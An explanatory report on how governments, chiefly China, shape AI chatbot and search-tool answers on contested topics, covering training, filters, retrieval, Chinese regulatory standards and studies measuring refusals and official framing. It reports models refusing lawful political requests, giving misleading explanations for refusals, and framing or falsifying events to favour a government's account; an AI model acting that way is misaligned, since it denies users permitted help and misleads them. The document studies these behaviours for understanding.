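# State influence on what AI search tools say about contested topics

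## How does an AI search tool produce an answer, and where can a government intervene?

An AI search tool uses a language model to answer questions in prose, usually after fetching web pages. Examples include Google's AI Mode and the search function in OpenAI's ChatGPT. These tools give the reader one finished account instead of the list of links to compare that an ordinary search engine returns. Governments have an interest in that account when the topic is contested, meaning that people publicly dispute facts, values or political claims about it, or that a government forbids them to.

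Some states, chiefly China, legally require developers to make a model's answers fit the government's political positions, which results in a state-aligned model. Many other commercial models are commercially opaque, meaning that their developers have no openly declared duty of this kind but disclose too little about data, training and instructions for outsiders to explain the answers.

A user might ask an AI search tool, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" On the night of 3 to 4 June 1989, the Chinese army used tanks and live fire to clear pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing, killing civilians. The Chinese government suppresses discussion of the event. A government that wanted the tool to answer differently could act at any of several stages. This section uses a hypothetical government to illustrate each stage.

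### Pretraining

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company uses public web pages, data from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It filters out material such as spam, hate speech and adult content. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has to complete sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights end up reflecting patterns in the text and do not store copies of the documents.

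The government in the illustration could order the developer to delete every document about the killings before training starts. The model might then give a vague account of student protests, invent something, or repeat whatever official version remained in the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of deletion on biology rather than politics. The researchers removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models had little knowledge of the subject and performed no worse on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the subject. But when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question, as a search tool would, the models could use it. Deletion alone would therefore not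 stop an AI search tool from finding an account of June 1989 on the web and repeating it. A famous event is probably also harder to delete than a laboratory technique, because biographies, travel guides and film reviews mention it.

### Post-training

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it how to answer, what to refuse and which answers to prefer. In the most common method, described in *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the training program rewards the main model for answers that score well. Developers can also replace the human comparisons with written principles. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses such rewards to train it to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth. Researchers use the word "alignment" for making a model behave as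 its developer, or whoever directs the developer, intends, whether or not that intention is good.

In the illustration, the graders would mark down any answer that mentions shooting and reward polite refusals or answers about the restoration of order. The weights would still reflect the accounts of the killings, but the model would seldom mention the killings.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found this split between knowledge and expression in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and study. Frank asked four models a question in Chinese about Tiananmen Square. One produced party propaganda, one gave facts, one fabricated and one avoided the question. In a separate experiment, Frank cancelled the internal signal that marks a question as politically sensitive, and most of the models tested then gave accurate accounts. One substituted wrong historical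 events, so a model's knowledge cannot always be fully separated from the restriction.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a model before and after post-training. The researchers adjusted the earlier version of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the later version. The two still differed on prompts about topics sensitive in China. A pair of Llama-2 models from the American company Meta did not show this difference. The result is consistent with a restriction that arose during post-training, but it cannot show that the restriction was deliberate.

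### Hidden instructions and filters

The provider adds a deployment layer around the weights, consisting of hidden instructions, filters and a connection to the web. The hidden instructions, or system prompt, are text that the provider places before the user's question in every conversation. Anthropic publishes its own. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) directs the model to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and lets it give a fair overview of existing positions instead.

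Hidden instructions can give a model facts as well as rules for how to behave. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced one from Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's suspension of access to two other models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. Opus 5's training data ends before the suspension, so without a web search the instruction is the model's only source for it. In the Tiananmen case, one added sentence could direct the model to call the events a "political disturbance" and give no casualty figures.

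A filter is a separate program that inspects the question, the answer or both, and blocks whatever breaks its rules. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case where the programming interface of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw another Chinese system, Yi-large, replace a finished answer critical of President Xi Jinping with a refusal. A filter like this would hide the model's account of June 1989 from the user without changing that account.

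### Retrieval and the written answer

A chatbot with no web connection answers from the patterns in its weights without looking up sources, and its information stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic gives the end of June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 and instructs the model to suggest a web search for anything newer.

An AI search tool adds retrieval by fetching documents for the model to answer from. Google explains that in its AI features the model generates several related queries from the user's question. Google's ranking systems find pages for those queries in its search index, so a page outside the index cannot appear. The model then writes an answer from the pages found, with links. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process in which ChatGPT rewrites the question into narrower queries, sends them to partner search providers, and may follow up with more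 specific ones. OpenAI warns that the results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

For the Tiananmen question, the queries might be "Tiananmen 4 June 1989" and "Tiananmen death toll". The imagined government could press search companies to drop certain pages, block crawlers (the programs that collect pages for an index) from archives it controls, or publish enough pages of its own to fill the top results. The model could then summarise its sources faithfully and still give a one-sided answer.

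AI search tools don't search the web for every question. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown may not. It could answer a question about last week's protests from pages it retrieves, and the Tiananmen question from what the model learned in training. A government that controlled what the tool retrieves would then affect only the answer about last week's protests.

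The model writes the answer one token at a time, based on the question, the hidden instructions and any fetched pages. The choice of tokens is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The stages can also conflict. For example, a tool might fetch an accurate newspaper report of the shootings but leave them out of its summary because of its post-training.

### What each intervention requires

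Ball and Hackemann rate three places where a developer, or a state working through one, can alter a model's answers.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Post-training | Control at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The weights | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
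| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they leave out retrieval. Intervening at pretraining is expensive because the model has to be trained again. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1 per cent of their training computation for filtering, so a developer already planning to train a new model could add a political filter with very little extra computation.

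"Superficial" refers to how little the model is changed, and a filter at deployment can still remove the whole answer from a user's screen. The depth of a restriction matters more for how far it spreads than for how much it can hide. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction on the provider's servers affects only that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights is copied along with the model. For example, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it, meaning smaller models that learned from its output. That would not happen if the censorship were only a filter on DeepSeek's own servers.

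Outsiders can remove a restriction from published weights, however. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes independent groups that edited R1's weights until the model answered political questions, while preserving most of its other abilities. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, or see which restrictions are in the weights and which are in a filter.

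### What a user can notice

Steering can take several forms, and they differ a good deal in how visible they are. The sample answers are invented.

| Form | What it is | Tiananmen illustration | Can a user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer openly declines the request | "I can't discuss this topic." | Yes, but not the cause |
| Deflection | The reply avoids the question without openly declining | A paragraph on the square's size and architecture | Usually |
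| Omission | The answer leaves out a fact that matters | Students protested for weeks and left the square on 4 June | Only with prior knowledge |
| Framing | Emphasis, wording and omissions favour one view, without necessarily any false statement | The authorities ended a period of disorder, and decades of growth followed | Seldom, without other accounts to compare |
| Falsehood | The answer contains an untrue statement | Nobody died | Only by checking |

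Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use "hard censorship" for refusals and "soft censorship" for the omission or playing down of important facts. They take an error message, or the same stock sentence in reply to many different questions, as a sign that a refusal comes from a filter, and varied wording as a sign that it comes from training. These assumptions are reasonable but not conclusive, since training can also produce stock phrases.

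Even when a model openly refuses to answer, the user can learn little about why. Models also refuse for safety reasons or because they don't know the answer, so *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) treats only some refusals as political censorship. The user can't rely on the model's own explanation either. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports its tests of models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of criticism of Donald Trump.

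When a model steers an answer instead of refusing, the influence is much harder for researchers and users to detect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied models that describe pictures. One model described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 per cent of the explicit refusals but under 5 per cent of the answers that advanced the official account. The links in an AI search tool help readers check what an answer took from its sources, but they do not help with pages the tool never fetched.

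### Disputed facts, disputed values and closed matters

Whether an answer is slanted depends partly on the kind of disagreement it addresses. How many people died in Beijing in June 1989 is a factual dispute that better evidence could narrow, and a fair answer would give the range of estimates, from a few hundred to several thousand. Whether a government may ever use force against peaceful protesters for the sake of stability is a dispute about values that historical records can't settle, so a fair answer would give the main positions.

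The evidence that soldiers shot civilians is strong, and the matter counts as contested only because a government has banned open discussion of it. An answer that gives an official denial equal weight would treat that ban as evidence.

Governments also restrict debate on questions of value. Thailand's lèse-majesté laws punish insults to the monarchy. In the Oversight Board's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited those laws when it declined to write a protest flyer against the king, although the testers had sent the request from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The Board could not establish the cause of the refusal, and the model's mention of the laws does not prove that they were the cause.

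### Routes of state influence

A government rarely has its hands on a model, so it usually works through the companies and publishers that do. The main routes are these:

- Direct rules oblige developers to train, test or filter their models so that the answers stay within set limits, as China's do.
- Control of the media changes the text from which models learn, including models that foreign companies train.
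- A state can influence the sources that a tool retrieves by affecting which pages exist, which ones search engines index and which ones rank highest.
- Purchasing power allows a government to write political requirements into its contracts for AI services.
- Legal or informal pressure, from formal removal requests to public accusations of bias, may lead a company to change a model even where no rule prescribes its answers.

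Informal pressure is the hardest of these to document. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions while the company was defending its political neutrality in the United States. The timing suggests that political pressure may have played a part, but a company may also want a neutral product for commercial reasons.

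## What must developers do where the state prescribes acceptable answers?

China regulates AI answers at several stages, from the choice of training text to the filters on a finished reply. A 2023 government regulation sets out general legal duties, and technical standards from 2025 turn those duties into numbers that a company can test its model against. The company must also file its model with the regulator before offering it to the public.

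### The 2023 regulation

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A university or company that builds a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

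Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve official values including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, undermines social stability, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information".

Many countries prohibit incitement to terrorism. A ban on harming the nation's image is different because a true statement can violate it. For example, an accurate account of the 1989 shootings in Beijing could fall under such a ban.

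The provider is legally responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have it blocked.

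The Chinese government says it wants to promote the "healthy development" of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. It gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" supervision. In these terms, a politically harmful answer is a safety fault, much like a leak of private data. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, also from 2023, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread falsehoods. Colville, Yang and colleagues object in *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, that the Communist Party decides what counts as manipulation or falsehood.

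### The list of risks and the status of the standard

The main technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several companies that build models, among them Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

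- eight violations of core socialist values, which closely follow the bans in Article 4
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, belief, sex or age
- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures in sensitive uses such as medical advice: gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness.

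The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance firm, lists this one as recommended and a separate standard on labelling AI-generated content as mandatory. Missing one of the figures therefore doesn't by itself break the law. But in practice a company has little choice but to follow the standard, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explanation of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The CAC asks for the documents the standard describes when a company applies to launch a model.

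Some of the standard's figures are requirements in the main text, while others are in an appendix marked "for reference".

| What the developer must show | Figure | Place in GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy material in a sample from one data source | At most 5% | Main text |
| Filtered training data free of risks | At least 96% in manual checks, 98% in software checks | Appendix |
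| Size of the keyword library | At least 10,000 | Appendix |
| Size of the general test-question bank | At least 2,000 | Appendix |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | Main text |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | Appendix |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | Appendix |

### Choosing and filtering the training text

A developer considering a foreign news site as a source of training text must first check a random sample of the site. If more than 5 per cent of the content carries any of the first 29 risks, the developer may not collect from the site. Otherwise, it repeats the check on the text it collects.

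Developers must reject a whole source if more than 5 per cent of the sampled material is banned. If 60 of 1,000 sampled pages harm the nation's image, for example, the developer may not use the other 940 either. If only 40 do, it may use the site but must still filter out the banned pages, because the standard requires filtering of all training data.

After filtering, staff check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and software checks at least a tenth of the total. The pass rates of 96 and 98 per cent apply to these checks, so the standard allows some banned material that the filters missed.

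A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers only training data (State Administration for Market Regulation, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范*, 2025). It repeats the 5 per cent limit and puts the pass rates of 96 and 98 per cent in its main text. Developers must record the web address of every site they use. They need at least two sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1 per cent of that type.

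A developer that trains on foreign text must also combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic text in the same training batch. The standard gives no figure, and it counts text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as foreign. Domestic text has mostly passed through Chinese censorship already, so the rule can shift a model towards official accounts even if the developer deletes nothing. The earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), did not include this rule or the 5 per cent limit among its requirements.

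Developers can also train models on text that officials have approved. The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens* describes a public collection of 50 billion tokens from a committee linked to the CAC. The collection is probably too small to train a capable model by itself, since Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. But a developer could add it to other data or use it in post-training.

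Li Dong, who works at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, wants the state to go much further. Li argues in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024) that a model's political stance depends mainly on its training text, and proposes a national collection of Chinese-language training text, open to all and with the "correct political direction", to give China more influence over international opinion. This is one scholar's proposal, not government policy.

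According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 10*, a ministry commissioned a laboratory at the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, to build a platform that simulates better ways of communicating "mainstream values", meaning the Party's values.

### Training refusals and acceptable answers

For post-training, staff write or label example answers, a task the standard calls safety annotation. One example might pair a question about June 1989 with a polite refusal. Staff must first pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every safety example. Bit Wise reports that a draft standard on annotation required at least 30 per cent of all annotations to be safety annotations.

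The developer then tests the model with three banks of questions:

- **General questions.** This bank covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. The developer samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
- **Questions to refuse.** This bank has at least 500 questions on the political and discrimination risks. The developer samples at least 300, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them.
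- **Questions to answer.** This bank also has at least 500 questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300.

The questions a model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying for the country. A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail. The developer has to teach it answers that carry none of the political risks, which in practice means answers framed in a way the government can accept. Colville and colleagues connect this to the Party's policy of "public opinion guidance", which includes choosing what people hear as well as withholding information.

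The tests are weaker than the percentages make them seem. Developers write the questions and run the tests themselves. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but the test procedure doesn't require new questions for the second round, so a high score may be partly due to the model having learned the test. Bit Wise adds that the draft required only single questions and answers, not deliberate attempts to trick the model into a forbidden reply.

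### Filters in the running service

The keyword library must contain at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so the developer decides how to distribute most of the 10,000 entries. The commercial and privacy risks need no keywords. Bit Wise concludes from this weighting that political censorship is the regulators' main concern.

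Developers use keywords and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to screen training data, users' questions and the model's answers. The standard calls for developers to update the keywords weekly and the test questions monthly. A developer can add a town's name to the keyword list on the day a protest starts there. Colville and colleagues report that the leading chatbots of ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba no longer answer questions about developing events such as protests.

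A provider must announce that it will suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. It must also employ staff to monitor the service and keep up with national policy. A model that runs offline on a phone needs its own keyword filter, which the provider updates when the phone reconnects.

### Filing with the regulator

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before launch. The company hands over its annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. The authorities also get access to the model and run their own tests, so a company can meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still fail.

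Local offices may ask for more than the standard does. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Another 481 applications had completed registration, a simpler procedure at local offices for products that connect to a model already on file. Each product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number.

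This procedure gives the recommended standard most of its force. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the system works by keeping non-compliant companies out of the market, so any business that builds on a domestic model is using one that has passed. Foreign companies face the same barrier. Apple obtained approval to launch its AI features in China on condition that it use Alibaba's Qwen model and work with Baidu's search engine, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly review by Human Rights in China.

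### Why developers may refuse too much

When a provider breaks the Interim Measures, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections or suspend the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. The measures set no penalty for refusing a harmless question. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised penalties for cybersecurity violations (Wang, 2026, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*).

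A company can have an incentive to refuse questions that it could probably answer lawfully. Let *p* be the probability that an answer breaks the rules, *L* the company's loss from a violation, and *c* its loss from annoying a user with a needless refusal. The expected loss is *pL* from answering and (1 − *p*)*c* from refusing. If *L* is 1,000 times *c*, refusing has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent. The company would then refuse even questions that it had a 99 per cent chance of answering lawfully.

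Developers also have two reasons to limit refusals. Their chatbots compete for users, who dislike refusals, and the standard limits needless refusals to 5 per cent. But that limit is a weak protection because the developer writes the test questions and can choose easy ones. A question about the geography of Sichuan counts as much as one about the causes of the 1959 famine.

Enforcement is also uneven. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expresses doubt that companies racing to release models will follow all the guidelines. Chinese lawyers told ChinaTalk that the rules on tracing training data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing said that companies could hide non-compliant data from regulators. Officials can check a chatbot's answers by using it, but they need the company's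 cooperation to check trillions of tokens of training data. Developers therefore probably have a stronger reason to control answers than to clean their training data. Alibaba has asked for rules with fewer controls on training data and more on output.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

The government's aims and the 31 risks are public, and so are the numerical thresholds, such as the requirement that a model refuse 95 per cent of a set of questions. Outsiders can't see the companies' test questions, keyword lists or security assessments, or the criteria that CAC staff use in their own tests.

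Colville and colleagues found a set of sample questions that appears to come from the committee behind the standard. It includes a question about how to use social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, listed under separatism, and one about when human rights can justify destabilising a country, listed under subversion. The samples show how broadly officials interpret the categories, although companies almost certainly use other questions too.

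CSET observes that China's standards body often withholds the full text of new AI standards for months. For example, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025, but the text did not appear online until the end of June.

Informal instructions are even harder to trace. HRIC reports that the website China Digital Times published 718 leaked directives that the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020. The directives contain detailed demands about particular content. They predate today's chatbots, but they show that Chinese regulators supplement published rules with private orders, and AI companies may well receive similar ones.

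### Other states and proposed rules

General speech laws can pressure developers without mentioning language models. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false" information about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law banned online propaganda against the state. A company that offers a chatbot in such a country has reason to stop it from giving certain answers, but neither law sets keyword counts or refusal rates.

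China is also promoting its principles abroad. Its Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for other countries' sovereignty and strict obedience to their laws. The initiative is a high-level proposal and doesn't oblige other governments to copy China's tests, but Wang argues that wide adoption of its approach would weaken protection for free expression and access to information. In July 2026 China launched an AI cooperation body with 29 member countries.

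China may add more rules. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that in late 2025 the CAC was planning measures for AI services that interact with users in a human-like way.

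## How do models built under such rules answer contested questions?

Chinese developers do not publish the tests they run for the regulator, so outsiders study the models by questioning them. These studies show that Chinese models refuse questions about Chinese politics far more often than foreign models do. Many recent Chinese models rarely refuse, but often give the government's account instead. Some answers contradict that account. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a test for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, whether China violates human rights. The model answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others.

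### Refusals, short answers and errors

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The questions covered events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations because answers vary between attempts.

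| Model | Year | Refusals, asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% (OpenAI's three models only) |

The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, with BaiChuan's averaging 172 characters. The Chinese models' answers were still shorter on average when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

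An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it missed the key facts. Some answers disputed the question, including one model's reply that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One model's answer about internet censorship covered lawful management and a "clean space" online but not the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another model gave a made-up answer that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

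The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of censorship than the refusals are. Two of the Chinese models had error rates within the range of OpenAI's models, and a model may invent a biography simply because it knows little about the person.

Restrictions can also affect harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

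Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from early 2025. Developers have since replaced them several times, so these rates do not apply to current products.

### Can training data explain the gap?

A model trained on censored Chinese text might know little about a banned event even if its developer had added no restrictions. Pan and Xu looked for signs of this in two comparisons.

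The researchers first asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause of the refusals, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that China's censored search engine Baidu covers. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these. If Chinese companies simply had weaker technology or customers with different tastes, the gap should have appeared on these questions too.

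Pan and Xu acknowledge that neither comparison rules out the training data as a partial cause. A model can carry what it learned from Chinese text into its English answers. Censors also delete text on sensitive topics specifically, so training on censored text could itself produce a gap on those topics.

The form of the answers is better evidence, because a model with gaps in its knowledge would be expected to give vague or invented answers, while a stock apology is more likely to come from post-training or a filter. The comparison of Qwen2.5 before and after post-training, described earlier, also points to post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a similar but weaker result for an older DeepSeek model, where China-sensitive prompts ranked in the top 5 per cent of topic groups.

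Even if developers added the restrictions deliberately, this would not prove that regulation made them do it. Chinese and American developers work under different laws, but they also differ in their data, staff and customers, and nobody can assign regulations to companies at random. The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the 2023 regulation took effect and refused to answer far less often than the other Chinese models. This difference may reflect the regulation's effect, but ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain it.

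The regulator's own reports make the link more plausible. In an account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

### Which political requests do Chinese models refuse?

In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues tested whether models' refusals follow the same pattern, which a refusal rate does not show.

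According to the theory, criticism can help an authoritarian government by alerting it to corrupt officials and failing policies it might not otherwise hear about. Posts that help people organise are more dangerous to the government, because people are more willing to protest when they expect many others to join.

If models follow the same logic, they should refuse requests about China more often than requests about other countries, since a petition in Canada does not threaten the Chinese government. They should also refuse more often when a request would help people organise, even in support of the government.

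Liu and colleagues tested four Chinese models, four American ones, and two small open-weight models, one from each country. They wrote 216 requests from an imaginary citizen about lawful, peaceful politics, covering 18 topics such as the minimum wage and election procedures. The requests varied in three ways:

- **Place.** The same request was set in China, in a foreign democracy or in fictional towns. Only the city names and the word for the government changed.
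- **Opinion.** The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.
- **Collective action.** The citizen wanted help either with organising other people, for example in a petition drive, or with a task done alone, such as research or writing.

The first table shows how often the models openly refused English requests set in each place.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
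|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | Under 1% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

Changing the setting of a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. For example, Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The models treated requests set in fictional places nearly the same as those set in foreign ones, so they were not just reacting to the mention of a place.

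The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. This may be because answering could put a user in legal danger there, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

The second table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three places.

| The citizen's view of the policy | Task done alone | Organising other people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 24% | 54% |
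| Opposes the government | 42% | 66% |

The models' refusal rate rose by 27 points when a request involved organising other people and by 15 points when it involved opposing the government. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of the government, which a model trained only to promote the government would probably have helped with. For non-political activities, organising people raised refusals by only 8 points, so a general tendency to refuse organising requests explains little of the effect.

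But the models were less selective than the censors in the theory. They refused 42 per cent of requests that opposed the government without organising anyone. That figure includes requests set in other countries, so the rate for those set in China was probably higher.

The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models correctly labelled 95 per cent of the critical ones as not mobilising anyone.

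The incentive to refuse too much, described earlier, may explain the refusals. Unlike the government, a company also learns nothing useful from allowing criticism. General safety training or the training data could also play a part, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. Liu and colleagues found that a high refusal rate did not mean a model's restrictions were hard to get around.

A broader comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but randomly shuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large 24 per cent of the time. That difference disappeared when the researchers left out two American models. This result does not contradict Pan and Xu, who asked mostly factual questions. The political requests in this comparison were for help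 with things such as manipulating elections and staging coups, which American models also have good reason to refuse.

### From refusal to the official account

Yang and colleagues measured refusal and official framing separately. They gave seven Chinese and two foreign models pictures and questions about subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and collected 21,708 answers. An LLM judge, a language model used to rate other models' answers, marked an answer as official framing if it advanced the Chinese government's account against the documented facts. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusal and official framing moved in opposite directions.

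| Model | Release | Refusals | Official framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

About three-quarters of the framed answers replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. One model called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". Half of the framed answers openly endorsed the official position, and these endorsements became more common with each generation of Qwen.

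The newer models also wrote about four times as much, which gave them more room for framing. The four generations differ in size, and the last has a new architecture, so a change in political training is only one possible explanation. Four data points are too few to establish a trend statistically.

The measured rates depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged framing 3.2 times as often in Chinese models' answers as in foreign models' answers, but with GPT-5.5 the ratio was only 1.6. Both judges missed more than half of the framing that at least two of three human experts identified, so the true rates may be higher. The experts often disagreed about what counted as framing.

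Chinese and foreign models differed most on sensitive subjects. Chinese models framed 18 per cent of their answers about sensitive pictures, compared with 6 per cent for foreign models. For less sensitive pictures, the figures were under 4 per cent for Chinese models and under 1 per cent for foreign models.

Larger and newer models behave similarly in tests. Ozerov asked hundreds of questions and found that recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions, although DeepSeek's latest model refuses often.

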